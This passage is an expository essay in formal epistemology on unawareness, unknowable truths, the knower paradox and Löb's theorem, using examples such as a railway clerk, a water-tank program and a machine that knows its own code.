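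Brian Hedden and Kevin Dorst argue that almost all evidence is partly higher-order. If ordinary probabilistic reasoning failed for all such evidence, it would fail almost everywhere. Elmitt (2026) replies that there are two kinds of higher-order evidence, and that the usual rules still hold once the two are separated. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) apply the idea of higher-order evidence to the cross-examination of witnesses. A lawyer who shows that a witness had poor eyesight or a bad memory gives the witness and the jury a reason to trust the witness's account less, without showing that it is false.

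In these cases the warning comes from outside, from an altimeter, an evaluator or a lawyer, and there is evidence that people are poor at finding such warnings by introspection. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers judged the quality of stockings. They chose the stockings at the right-hand end of the row four times as often as those at the left, but explained their choices by the knit, weave or workmanship. Ambardekar accepts such findings for the sake of argument, but replies that people can reflect on a belief without identifying why they hold it. A shopper can ask whether the stockings on the left are just as well made without knowing why she chose the ones on the right. To the separate objection that reflection seldom changes people's minds for the better, Ambardekar answers that the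 evidence concerns people who reflect alone and does not show that reflecting with others fails too.

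## Ignorance of things the system has never conceived of

The pilot could treat her altimeter reading as a warning because she had heard of hypoxia. A pilot who had never heard of it would read 10,825 feet and see no reason to doubt her fuel calculation. She would be unaware of hypoxia rather than unsure whether she had it, because the question could not occur to her. The clerk who has never heard of request stops is unaware in the same way.

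*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes a person who hires a builder without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid a driveway where he wants it. He does not know that the regulations forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. Economists care about such cases because people cannot write contract terms for events they do not foresee.

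Uncertainty is easier to represent than unawareness. Someone who wonders whether the regulations forbid the driveway has two possibilities in mind, and the standard model contains a state for each. Someone unaware of the question has neither possibility in mind, but the model must still contain a state for the true one.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish several meanings of "unaware": failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to think of it, and being unable to process a sentence about it. Inspector Gregory, in the Sherlock Holmes story, is unaware in the first sense. He understands that the dog did nothing in the night, but he does not attend to it until Holmes mentions it. Economists usually use the word in the second sense.

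### A list of what the system is aware of

In 1994 the economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined unawareness in terms of knowledge alone, so that a system is unaware of p if it does not know p and does not know that it does not know p. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this misclassifies overconfident people. Suppose an investor is certain that he knows a firm is profitable, but it is hiding losses through fraud. He does not know that the firm is profitable, and he does not know that he does not know. The definition therefore classifies him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has a strong belief about it. He may instead lack the concept of a sophisticated kind of fraud.

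Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern avoided this problem in 1988 by representing awareness separately. As Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, explains, they add to each state a list of the sentences the system is aware of there. Write Ap if p is on the list. Explicit knowledge, written Xp, is again knowledge in the standard sense plus awareness:

Xp = Kp ∧ Ap

Let s be "the 7.40 runs on Sundays" and r be "the 7.40 makes a request stop". The clerk's list contains s but no sentence that mentions r. The sentence "r or not r" is true in every state, so K(r or not r) holds, but she does not know it explicitly. Necessitation therefore fails for explicit knowledge.

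Most authors add two restrictions. A sentence is on the list exactly when all the basic statements in it are, and the list is the same in every state the system considers possible. In S5, negative introspection then survives in a weaker form:

¬Xp ∧ Ap → X¬Xp

The clerk explicitly knows that she does not know whether the 7.40 runs, because s is on her list. She has no such knowledge about request stops. She also cannot explicitly know "I am unaware of r", because that sentence mentions r.

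The lists can also represent other limits. A modeller could include only the sentences whose truth the system can work out within a minute, which would cover the clerk's difficulty with the sixty-station tour. But the lists record what the system is aware of without explaining it. Schipper also finds knowledge without awareness hard to interpret, and compares it to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. The model also describes the system from outside. If the clerk saw a diagram of her own unawareness, she would read about request stops and become aware of them.

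### The impossibility theorem

Economists hoped to treat unawareness as an operator on events, like K, instead of using lists of sentences. The obvious first step was to drop negative introspection, because it rules out ignorance of one's own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues use a variation on the Holmes story to show why this is not enough.

A dog barks if a man breaks in (state a), and a cat howls if a strange dog breaks in (state b). If nobody breaks in (state c), both stay quiet. Watson recognizes a and b when they occur, but at c he misses the significance of the silence and rules nothing out. At c, he does not know that a man has broken in, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility that a man has broken in. This happens only at c, so the event that he is unaware of this possibility is {c}. Watson cannot know {c} in any state, and he always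 knows that he does not know it. He therefore counts as aware of {c}, the event of his own unawareness.

They impose three conditions to exclude such results. In what follows, U(E) is the event that the system is unaware of E, Ω is the set of all states, and ∅ is the empty set.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | A system unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. |
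| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | A system never knows, of a particular event, that it is unaware of it. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | A system unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E. |

Necessitation, which here means K(Ω) = Ω, completes the assumptions. The proof is short.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) lies inside U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) lies inside ¬K¬K(U(E)).
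3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is Ω. Therefore U(E) lies inside ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) is Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. Therefore U(E) is empty too.

Since E could be any event, the system is never unaware of anything.

By KU introspection, "I do not know that I am unaware of request stops" is true of the clerk in every state. In the standard model, this sentence is therefore the same event, Ω, as "it is raining or it is not". The clerk knows that it is raining or it is not, so in the model she also knows the sentence about request stops, although she could not formulate it.

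*On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) argues that any real unawareness violates necessitation, so the principle cannot count against the standard model. But Dekel and colleagues also prove a version of their result that replaces necessitation with monotonicity, the principle that a system that knows an event also knows every event containing it. Every event lies inside Ω, so a system that knows anything knows Ω. By step 3, a system that is unaware of something does not know Ω, so it knows nothing. To keep the three conditions, one must give up both necessitation and monotonicity.

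### States with different vocabularies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, escape the theorem by using several sets of states, each with its own vocabulary. With the clerk's two statements, s and r, there are four sets:

- four states that settle both s and r
- two states that settle only s
- two states that settle only r
- one state that settles neither

The event "the 7.40 makes a request stop" contains the three states where r is true, and its negation contains the three where r is false. The other three states belong to neither, because their vocabulary does not include r. In the standard model, by contrast, every state belongs either to an event or to its negation.

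Suppose that the 7.40 runs on Sundays (s) and makes a request stop (r). The actual state settles both s and r, but the clerk considers possible only the two states that settle s alone. Neither of these belongs to the event "the 7.40 makes a request stop", so she does not know that the train makes one. The event "the clerk does not know that the 7.40 makes a request stop" also contains only states with r in their vocabulary, so she does not know that she does not know. She is unaware of request stops, but she still knows that she does not know whether the train runs on Sundays.

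All three conditions hold in this model, but the proof fails at the last step. The negation of K(U(E)) now contains only the states in which E can be expressed. The states the clerk considers possible lie outside that set, so she does not know the negation.

Heifetz and colleagues apply the model to trade. In Schipper's version, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither is aware of the other's event. If each gives the event they are aware of a 50% chance, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer at $110, so both expect to gain from a sale at $100. Standard no-trade theorems rule out trade based only on differences in information when the traders' rationality is common knowledge. Unawareness makes such trade possible even between people who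 reason perfectly about everything they can conceive of.

Still, a sensible owner might wonder whether the buyer had thought of something he had not. The model has no sentence for that suspicion.

### Knowing that one has missed something

Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, add such a sentence. Their example is a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. She knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that she herself is unaware of, but she cannot name one. They extend the language of Fagin and Halpern with a variable x that stands for any sentence, and with ∃x for "there is an x such that". The order of the symbols then matters:

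X∃x¬Ax: I know that there is something I am unaware of.
∃xX¬Ax: there is something that I know I am unaware of.

The doctor's knowledge has the first form. It resembles knowing that someone is a teacher without knowing who.

Fritz and Lederman show how this is possible with a model that has only four states. In each state, the agent's concepts don't distinguish between certain states. She is aware of an event only if it contains all of those states or none of them.

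| State | States she considers possible | States her concepts do not distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 3 |

In every state there is some event she is unaware of, so at state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. But there is no single event that she is unaware of in all four states. Any event must contain both or neither of at least two of the states 2, 3 and 4. If it contains both or neither of 3 and 4, for example, she is aware of it at state 2. So at state 1 she cannot know of any particular event that she is unaware of it.

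This is a standard state-space model that satisfies necessitation, and the three conditions of the impossibility theorem hold at state 1. KU introspection fails at state 2, where she knows that she is unaware of the event {3}. Fritz and Lederman argue that this failure doesn't matter, because state 1 represents the situation they want to describe and the other states represent only what she considers possible there. The theorem requires its conditions to hold in every state, but the arguments for those conditions support requiring them only in states that represent the situation being described. Their reply seems right, so the title of the 1998 paper is too strong.

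A different defect in the first version of the quantified logic was that an agent could not be unsure whether she was aware of everything. Her list of sentences and the language were the same in every state she considered possible, so the list was complete in all of those states or in none. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) corrected this by giving each state its own language, so the same list can be complete in one possible state and incomplete in another.

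### Truths that a system cannot know about itself

A system can also have all the concepts it needs and still be unable to know a truth about itself. If p is true and the system does not know it, the system cannot know the statement "p is true and I do not know it." Frederic Fitch published the standard proof in 1963. Knowing this statement, written K(p ∧ ¬Kp), would imply both Kp and K¬Kp. Because only truths can be known, K¬Kp implies ¬Kp, which contradicts Kp.

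The proof uses neither introspection principle, so weakening S5 to S4 would not help. It also implies that if every truth is knowable, every truth is already known. If p were a truth that the system did not know, then "p and I do not know it" would also be true, and the system could not know that. Someone else can know it, however. For example, Bob may know that the train runs and that Ann does not know it runs.

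Yet a system, like the doctor, can know that there is a truth it does not know without being able to say which. When the water-tank program's gauge is blank, either the tank is full and the program does not know that it is, or the tank is not full and the program does not know that it is not. The program knows that one of these two descriptions is true, although it could never know either of them separately.

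Yamada (2026) shows in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that, in both S5 and KD45, the sentences unknowable in this sense are exactly the sentences φ equivalent to "φ and I do not know φ". This follows almost directly from the definition, because if φ is never known when it is true, adding "and I do not know φ" does not change the conditions under which it is true.

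The paper also gives a more informative test. It rewrites a sentence as a set of alternatives, each of which combines plain facts with claims about what the system knows or considers possible. The sentence is unknowable if every way of knowing it would make these facts and claims contradict each other. To know "p and I do not know p", for example, the system would need p to be true in every open state and false in at least one. But "p and I do not know p, or q and I do not know q" can be known, because p can be true and q false in one open state, while p is false and q true in another.

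In S5, a sentence is unknowable exactly when enough truthful announcements of it always make it false. For example, if a trusted colleague tells the clerk, "The 7.40 runs on Sundays and you do not know it", the sentence becomes false as soon as she accepts it. Wesley Holliday and Thomas Icard proved much of this in 2010, and Yamada connects it to the other descriptions of unknowability.

When there are several agents, sentences about what someone else knows can also be unknowable. For example, Ann cannot know "Bob knows that the train runs, but for all I know he does not". Yamada leaves awareness for future work, but it seems to add another source of unknowable sentences. "I have never conceived of request stops" may be true of the clerk, but she cannot explicitly know it, because understanding the sentence would give her the concept.

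Holliday also uses Fitch's result to argue against the plausibility condition. If nobody can know an event F, then "the system does not know F" is true in every state, so it is the event Ω. The system knows Ω, so by plausibility it must be aware of F, whatever concepts F involves. The corresponding condition for belief has the same flaw. At the start of the Second World War, many people had no concept of a nuclear weapon, yet the condition implies that they were aware of the event "a nuclear weapon will end the war, but we do not believe that it will". Holliday proves that a slightly weaker condition allows unawareness.

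### Can a system know whether it knows everything?

In *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Alex Rathke proves a related result from factivity and monotonicity alone, without assuming necessitation. The event K(Ω) contains the states in which the system knows Ω, so ¬K(Ω) contains those in which it does not.

1. By factivity, K(¬K(Ω)) lies inside ¬K(Ω).
2. Since ¬K(Ω) lies inside Ω, monotonicity puts K(¬K(Ω)) inside K(Ω).
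3. No state belongs to both K(Ω) and ¬K(Ω), so K(¬K(Ω)) is empty.

The system can therefore never know the event ¬K(Ω). Rathke interprets this event as a lack of knowledge about some part of the state space and concludes that an agent "cannot know if she knows everything or not".

The proof is correct, but it does not support that conclusion. By monotonicity, K(E) lies inside K(Ω) for every event E. In a state outside K(Ω), the system therefore knows no event, not even that it is either raining or not raining. So ¬K(Ω) is the event of knowing nothing, and the theorem shows only that a system that knows nothing does not know that it knows nothing.

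The water-tank program is a counterexample to the broader reading. Its original four-state model satisfies both factivity and monotonicity, yet in each state the program knows whether it knows every truth the model can express. When the gauge is blank, the program knows that there is a truth it does not know. When the gauge gives a reading, only one state is open, so the program knows every such truth and knows that it does.

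"Everything" here covers only what the model describes. The program has no state for a stuck gauge, so the model's result that the program knows everything should not reassure an engineer. If a system cannot tell whether it knows everything, a better explanation is that it may be unsure whether its vocabulary is complete, as in the later logic of Halpern and Rêgo.

Rathke also considers an agent who learns something new. The agent can then know that she previously lacked knowledge, but she still cannot tell whether anything remains to be learned. In the formal version, this again means discovering that she once knew nothing at all. The informal point is more useful. When the clerk first hears of request stops, she learns that she had been unaware of something, but she cannot be sure it was the last such thing.

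### What a system can do about it

According to Schipper, the economists Grant and Quiggin argue that agents can infer from past experience that there are probably contingencies they are unaware of. A system can quantify this inference by keeping a record of its surprises.

Suppose the water-tank program's log lists 200 faults, 12 of which are of a kind that appears only once. A standard estimate, developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next fault will be of a new kind at 12/200, or 6%. The reasoning is that if we remove one entry at random, the chance that its kind appears nowhere else in the log is exactly 12/200. The estimate for birthdays that appear once in a model's training text uses the same idea.

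The program can reserve this 6% for kinds of fault not on its list. Suppose it would give a diagnosis a probability of 98% if it considered only the known kinds. Allowing for an unknown kind reduces this to 0.94 × 98%, or about 92%. If the threshold for answering is 95%, the program should abstain or call an engineer, even though it cannot identify the unknown fault.

The estimate assumes that future faults will arise in the same way as past ones, so a new pump could make it worthless. It also counts only the surprises that someone noticed. For example, a gauge stuck at "full" on a half-empty tank may never appear in the log. The 6% figure also doesn't measure how much damage a new kind of fault would do.

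A system can also look for observations that none of its hypotheses explain well, as the robot did when it tested its model against a human's first ten orders. This method fails when an inadequate model happens to fit the observations, as Carey's example showed.

Other people's behaviour can also be evidence that one is unaware of something. If a buyer is eager to pay $100 for a share that the owner values at $90, the owner should ask what the buyer might have thought of that he has not. Schipper reports a theorem by Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung that speculative trade disappears when agents always consider it possible that they are unaware of something. Such caution can protect the owner, but to learn about the innovation he has to consult someone who is aware of it, as the doctor does when she refers her patient to the oncologist.

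## What happens when a system can make statements about its own beliefs

The family doctor who knows that there is something she is unaware of is generalising over sentences. To express this, Halpern and Rêgo had to add a variable for sentences to their logic, because K and B apply to only one particular sentence at a time. A system needs something similar to describe the limits of its knowledge in general terms. But a language that can generalise over its own sentences can often also form sentences that refer to themselves, and some of these contradict principles that seemed harmless when applied to sentences about trains and water tanks.

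### Operators and predicates

In S5 and KD45, K and B are operators, which, like "not", take a sentence and form a longer one. Operators can be nested, as in K¬Kp, but K can never apply to the sentence that contains it, because no sentence is a proper part of itself.

A system can represent knowledge as a predicate, like "is a prime number", which applies to the names of things. It can name sentences by giving each one a code number. If ⌜p⌝ is the number of the sentence p, then K(⌜p⌝) means "the sentence with this number is known". The number can belong to any sentence, including the one in which it appears. A variable can also replace the number, so the system can state "I believe some sentence that is false" or "Bill knows everything that Sue knows".

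Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, argues that agents need a knowledge predicate to make general statements about what they don't know. His example is a robot that knows the positions of three blocks. Someone adds a striped block without telling the robot, then asks it to put the striped block on top of another. The robot should ask where the striped block is, so it must first recognize that it doesn't know. An operator is enough for that. But the robot needs a predicate to state that it knows nothing at all about the block, as in "for every sentence x about the striped block, I do not know x".

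This sentence is itself about the striped block. If the robot knew the sentence, the sentence would be true, because knowledge is factive, and so the robot would not know it. The robot therefore cannot know the sentence, and a store that lists it as known is inconsistent. Bolander notes that a different definition of "about" avoids the problem. The definition could, for instance, count only sentences that do not mention knowledge. Still, the designer was only trying to describe ignorance and produced a self-referential sentence by accident.

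### The diagonal lemma

A better definition of "about" does not remove self-reference altogether, because arithmetic is enough to produce it. Consider templates, which are sentences with a blank for a number. To diagonalise a template is to write its own code number in the blank. Now take this template:

Diagonalising template number __ gives a sentence that is not known.

Suppose its code number is 5,000. Diagonalising it gives:

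Diagonalising template number 5,000 gives a sentence that is not known.

This second sentence describes the result of diagonalising template 5,000, and that result is the second sentence itself. The sentence is therefore equivalent to the claim that it is not known, although it contains no phrase such as "this sentence".

The diagonal lemma generalises the trick. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence s such that arithmetic proves

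s ↔ F(⌜s⌝)

where ↔ means "if and only if". The language only has to describe diagonalising, which is a computable operation on numbers, and a weak theory of addition and multiplication can do that. A system that knows some arithmetic and has a predicate for its own knowledge therefore has self-referential sentences, whether or not its designers wanted them.

### The knower paradox

The lemma, applied to the property "is not known", gives a sentence s equivalent to ¬K(⌜s⌝), or ¬Ks for short. Factivity and necessitation then lead to a contradiction.

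1. Suppose Ks. By factivity, s is true.
2. Since s is equivalent to ¬Ks, it follows that ¬Ks. This contradicts the supposition, so we have proved ¬Ks.
3. Since ¬Ks is equivalent to s, we have also proved s.
4. By necessitation, the system knows whatever is provable, so Ks. This contradicts step 2.

The argument does not use distribution or either introspection principle. Thomas Bradwardine discussed a version in the fourteenth century, and David Kaplan and Richard Montague rediscovered it in 1960. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) explains that they used a sentence equivalent to "my negation is known". They assumed factivity, knowledge of factivity, and knowledge of whatever follows in arithmetic from what one knows. In 1963, Montague used the sentence s above to reduce the assumptions to factivity and necessitation.

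The first three steps do not produce a contradiction on their own. *Reasoning about proof and knowledge* notes that with factive knowledge, a proposition equivalent to "I am unknown" can be true and unknown. Someone else can know it, just as someone other than Ann can know that "the train runs and Ann does not know it". But Ann has no way to prove this, whereas the system can prove s through steps 1 to 3, and necessitation then requires it to know s.

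The logician Raymond Smullyan presents the same problem as a puzzle in *Forever Undecided*. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, a native tells a visitor, "You will never know that I'm a knight." If he were a knave, this would be false, so the visitor would know that he was a knight, which is impossible because he isn't one. So he must be a knight. But a visitor who works this out seems to know it, which makes the native's statement false. Smullyan points out that there is no contradiction if the visitor is deaf, or walks away without thinking about the remark. The paradox needs an assumption about the visitor's reasoning, which is the role of necessitation in step 4. It does not need arithmetic, because the rules of the island already make "he is a knight" equivalent to "I will never know that he is a knight".

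### A similar contradiction for belief

Replacing knowledge with belief does not always avoid contradiction, even though beliefs can be false. Bolander proves this using a sentence b equivalent to ¬Bb, "I do not believe this sentence". This sentence leads to a contradiction for any system that believes the theorems of arithmetic and satisfies distribution, consistency and both introspection principles.

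1. Suppose Bb. The system believes that b is equivalent to ¬Bb, so by distribution it believes ¬Bb. By positive introspection it also believes Bb. Its beliefs are then inconsistent, which we have excluded, so ¬Bb.
2. By negative introspection, the system believes ¬Bb. By the equivalence and distribution, it believes b, which contradicts step 1.

These are the principles of KD45, applied to a predicate. Negative introspection supplies the last step of the contradiction. Richmond Thomason had proved a related result in 1980 without negative introspection. He assumed instead that, for any statement, the system believes that if it believes the statement, then the statement is true.

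### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a system can prove a sentence equivalent to the claim that that very sentence is provable. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can, by proving the more general theorem that if a system can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can prove p.

Write □p for "the system can prove p". The theorem relies on three conditions, which hold for provability in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers:

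- Necessitation: if the system can prove p, it can prove □p.
- Distribution: it can prove □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
- Positive introspection: it can prove □p → □□p.

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then p". The system can prove every line of the derivation below, which follows *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of an online logic textbook.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
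|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → p) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → p) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → p)) | necessitation, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → p) | distribution, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □p) | distribution, applied to the right side of line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | positive introspection |
| 7 | □L → □p | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □p → p | the theorem's assumption |
| 9 | □L → p | lines 7 and 8 |
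| 10 | L | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □L | necessitation, from line 10 |
| 12 | p | lines 9 and 11 |

The textbook compares Löb's proof to a joke proof that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and the result is a theorem instead of a paradox. For Henkin's sentence h, the assumption in line 8 holds because h is equivalent to □h, so the system can prove h.

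The assumption in line 8 is factivity, □p → p, for the single sentence p. A system that could prove this for every p could prove every sentence, including contradictions, so there is a limit to how far a program can trust its own proofs.

### Modest reasoners

Smullyan applied Löb's theorem to people by reading □p as "I believe p". The three conditions then describe a reasoner who believes the consequences of her beliefs and knows what she believes. If she comes to believe "if I believe p, then p is true", the theorem implies that she will believe p.

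Such a reasoner, if consistent, must be what Smullyan called modest. She trusts the particular beliefs she has grounds for, but has no general confidence that her beliefs are true. Suppose the railway clerk reasons this way and has read that the 7.40 runs. She can believe "if I believe that the 7.40 runs, then it runs", because she already believes that it runs. She has no information about the 9.50, but if she believed "if I believe that the 9.50 runs, then it runs", she would be committed to believing that it runs.

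In Moore's autoepistemic logic, the premise Bp → p has one stable expansion with p and another without. Adding the premise L ↔ (BL → p) removes the expansion without p. If the reasoner did not believe L, it would believe ¬BL, and L would follow. So the reasoner must believe both L and BL, which together imply p.

A more serious consequence of modesty for reporting ignorance is that a consistent clerk can never believe, of any sentence, that she does not believe it. Suppose she believes "I do not believe that the 9.50 runs". An "if … then" statement with a false first half is true, so she must also believe "if I believe that the 9.50 runs, then it runs". By Löb's theorem, she then believes that it runs. By positive introspection, she also believes that she believes this, which contradicts the belief she started with. The textbook gives the general result, □¬□p → □p, as an exercise.

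### Are the standard logics inconsistent?

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) concludes that the usual logics of knowledge and belief are unsuitable for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. In S4 and S5, which satisfy Löb's three conditions, factivity and necessitation make the system know Kp → p for every p, so by Löb's theorem it would know every p. In KD45, consistency and necessitation make the system believe "if I believe a contradiction, the contradiction is true", so by Löb's theorem it would believe the contradiction.

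Ahrenbach's replacement drops both introspection principles for belief. Knowledge remains factive and implies belief, and necessitation and distribution still hold. Under a further axiom, a system that believes p does not believe that it does not know p. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that a system takes its beliefs to be knowledge, Bp → BKp. Since knowledge implies belief, that principle would bring back positive introspection. A second, weaker logic requires only that a system that believes p does not know that it does not know p.

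S5 itself is still consistent, because the four-state model of the water tank satisfies all its principles, and a logic with a model cannot prove a contradiction. Löb's theorem follows only if one adds the sentence L, which S5 does not supply. The model also contains no event that could serve as the knower sentence s. When the gauge is blank, the program cannot tell w1 from w2. If s were true in both states, the program would know s in both, so s would be false in both. If s were false in either state, the program would not know s in either, so s would be true in both.

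Ahrenbach anticipates the reply that the logics need not contain such sentences. He points out that people can reason about them, and that logicians already use a self-referential definition of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Logicians usually define common knowledge of p as a sentence c that is equivalent to "p, and everyone in the group knows c".

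However, c and L refer to themselves in different ways. In the definition of common knowledge, c appears only positively, which means that if c held in more states, the right side could not hold in fewer. We can therefore find c by elimination. In the water-tank example, the program is a group of one and p is "the tank is full". We first suppose that c holds in all four states. The right side then holds in w1 and w3, where the tank is full. If c holds in just those two states, the program knows c only in w3, where the gauge reads "full", so the right side holds only there. If c holds only in w3, the right side still holds only in w3, so the search ends.

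For s, the same procedure never settles, because the candidate alternates forever between every state and no state. If s holds in all states, the program knows s everywhere, so ¬Ks holds in none. If s holds in no state, the program never knows s, so ¬Ks holds in all of them. The sentence L can cause the same problem because it appears in the "if" part of its own definition. A logic can therefore include common knowledge without including L or s. Gorbow uses the diagonal lemma to define common knowledge within a consistent theory.

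Both replacement logics keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, the only principles the knower paradox uses. They therefore become inconsistent if one adds s, as Ahrenbach's case for self-referential sentences seems to require. Ahrenbach tests whether Löb's theorem can be derived through the usual conditions, but the knower paradox does not use that theorem. His argument does show that if a standard logic's operator becomes an unrestricted predicate, the logic cannot keep all its principles.

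### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to restrict the language by keeping K as an operator. The clerk can still know that she does not know whether the 7.40 runs, and S5 still holds, but she can no longer make general statements such as "some of my beliefs are false".

A designer can also keep the predicate and restrict the principles. As Bolander recounts, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that the combinations in Montague's and Thomason's results become consistent if the principles apply only to "regular" sentences, which never apply K to a variable. The robot can then state that it knows nothing about the striped block, but it cannot use the principles to reason about that sentence. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later extended the result to a larger class of sentences. To find out which sentences can cause inconsistency, Bolander draws a graph with an arrow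 from each sentence to those it refers to, so a self-referential sentence lies on a loop.

Treating K as an operator prevents paradox only if the rest of the language is limited in what it can express. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim constructs a system in which formulas can encode other formulas and variables can stand for sentences, then derives the diagonal lemma and the knower paradox for an operator. Donald Perlis likewise argues in *Languages with Self Reference II* that the apparent advantages of operators disappear once a language can express self-reference and substitution.

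*Weakening factivity.* Alexander and Pedersen (2023), in *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic*, keep factivity true of the system but do not let the system know it. They prove that this makes a propositional version of the knower paradox consistent, even with positive introspection. An observer can use factivity to argue that the system does not know s, but the system cannot make this argument from what it knows. This also restricts necessitation, since factivity is now an axiom that the system does not know.

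Ordinary reports of ignorance are harder to derive when a program cannot use its knowledge of factivity, the principle that whatever is known is true. When the tank's gauge reads "not full", the program knows that the tank is not full. To conclude that it does not know that the tank is full, it would naturally reason that if it knew this, the tank would be full. That step uses factivity. Without it, the program needs another way to reach a conclusion that follows automatically in the standard model.

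Gorbow lets the system know that whatever is known is true, a version of factivity stated with a truth predicate. Given a proof of "p is true", the system can prove p, and vice versa. But it cannot always make this inference under a supposition. If it supposes that it knows s, it can infer "s is true" but not s itself, which blocks the paradox at its first step. Gorbow's theory proves that "p is true" is equivalent to p for a restricted class of sentences. Outside that class, the system loses a common way of testing a claim to knowledge, supposing that one knows something and seeing what would follow.

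Dropping factivity altogether leaves the modest reasoner, who cannot consistently report any ignorance of her own. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* shows that if she also has negative introspection, she must believe a contradiction. Suppose she does not believe a contradiction. Then she believes that she does not believe it, and by the result □¬□p → □p she believes it after all. This contradicts Ahrenbach's suggestion that, without factivity, both introspection principles could "live harmoniously with self-reference", although the logic itself is consistent.

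One way to avoid the paradox is to weaken necessitation, the rule that a system knows whatever it has proved. Smullyan's visitor avoids the paradox if he never works out what the native's remark implies. A designer could likewise stop a system from adding certain proved sentences to its store, but the system would then fail to know things that it has proved. A less arbitrary version uses time. If K means "I have derived this by step 1,000", then a sentence equivalent to "I have not derived this sentence by step 1,000" can be true, and the system can derive it at step 1,001 without contradiction. The drawback, as in step-logic, is that reports of ignorance cover only what the system had derived by a certain step.

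Giving up introspection removes the contradiction for belief, but does not help with factive knowledge. Suppose there are two states, and in each the system considers only the other possible. Let b be true in the first state and false in the second. The system does not believe b in the first state but does in the second, so b is equivalent to ¬Bb in both. Its beliefs are also consistent. But it is wrong about its own beliefs in both states, because in the first it believes that it believes b, and in the second it believes that it does not.

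Yamada points out a related problem. The sentence "p, and I do not believe p" is impossible to believe only if the system has consistent beliefs and positive introspection. Without positive introspection, the clerk could consistently believe "the 7.40 runs, and I do not believe that it runs". A system that can hold such a belief is poorly suited to reporting what it does and does not believe.

Of these remedies, restricting which sentences the principles apply to seems to sacrifice the least for such a system. The system loses some general statements but can still report accurately on particular questions, which it needs to do more often. Another approach gives up exactness instead, letting the system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities.

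## What a machine can know about its own program and its own soundness

A truthful machine can know that everything it knows is true or know exactly which program it is, but not both. This result applies to an idealised machine whose program prints, one after another, all the sentences it knows. Everything it prints is true. The machine knows arithmetic and whatever follows from what it knows, and it satisfies positive introspection.

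There are two things such a machine might know about its program, and they differ in the order of the symbols, like the two forms of the family doctor's knowledge. Let e stand for a program:

K∃e: I know that there is some program that prints what I know.

∃eK: there is a particular program that I know prints what I know.

William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine that knows it is truthful cannot also know exactly which program it is. He conjectured that it can know that it is some program, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 using theorems about ordinal numbers, which extend counting past the finite. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2018) constructs a truthful machine that knows its exact program but not that it is truthful.

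### Why a machine cannot know both

Reinhardt's contradiction can take the following form. Suppose the machine knows its own code and also knows that whatever it knows is true. It can then write a program D that runs a copy of this code and halts if the copy ever prints "D runs forever". (D can refer to itself by the same trick as a diagonalised template.)

1. Suppose the machine knows that D runs forever. It will eventually print this sentence, so D will halt. But by factivity D runs forever. This is a contradiction, so the machine does not know that D runs forever.
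2. D halts only if the machine comes to know that sentence. Therefore D runs forever.
3. The machine can follow steps 1 and 2 itself. It therefore knows that D runs forever, which contradicts step 1.

This is the knower paradox again, even though K is an operator. A machine that knows its own code can translate "I know p" into "program n prints p", a statement of arithmetic to which the diagonal lemma applies.

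The argument fails for Carlson's machine because the machine cannot write D without knowing which program to copy. Alexander's machine can write D but cannot complete step 1, because it does not know that it prints only truths. D does run forever. The machine will never prove this, but an observer who knows that the machine is truthful can.

### A machine whose axioms mention its own code

For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, the principles of knowledge except factivity, and the statement "what I know is exactly what program n prints". For each of these axioms, the set also includes the statement that the machine knows it.

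Another program, f(n), can print everything that follows from the set. For most n, f(n) and program n print different things, so the statement about program n is false. For example, if program n prints nothing, the statement implies that the machine knows nothing, although it has all the axioms of arithmetic.

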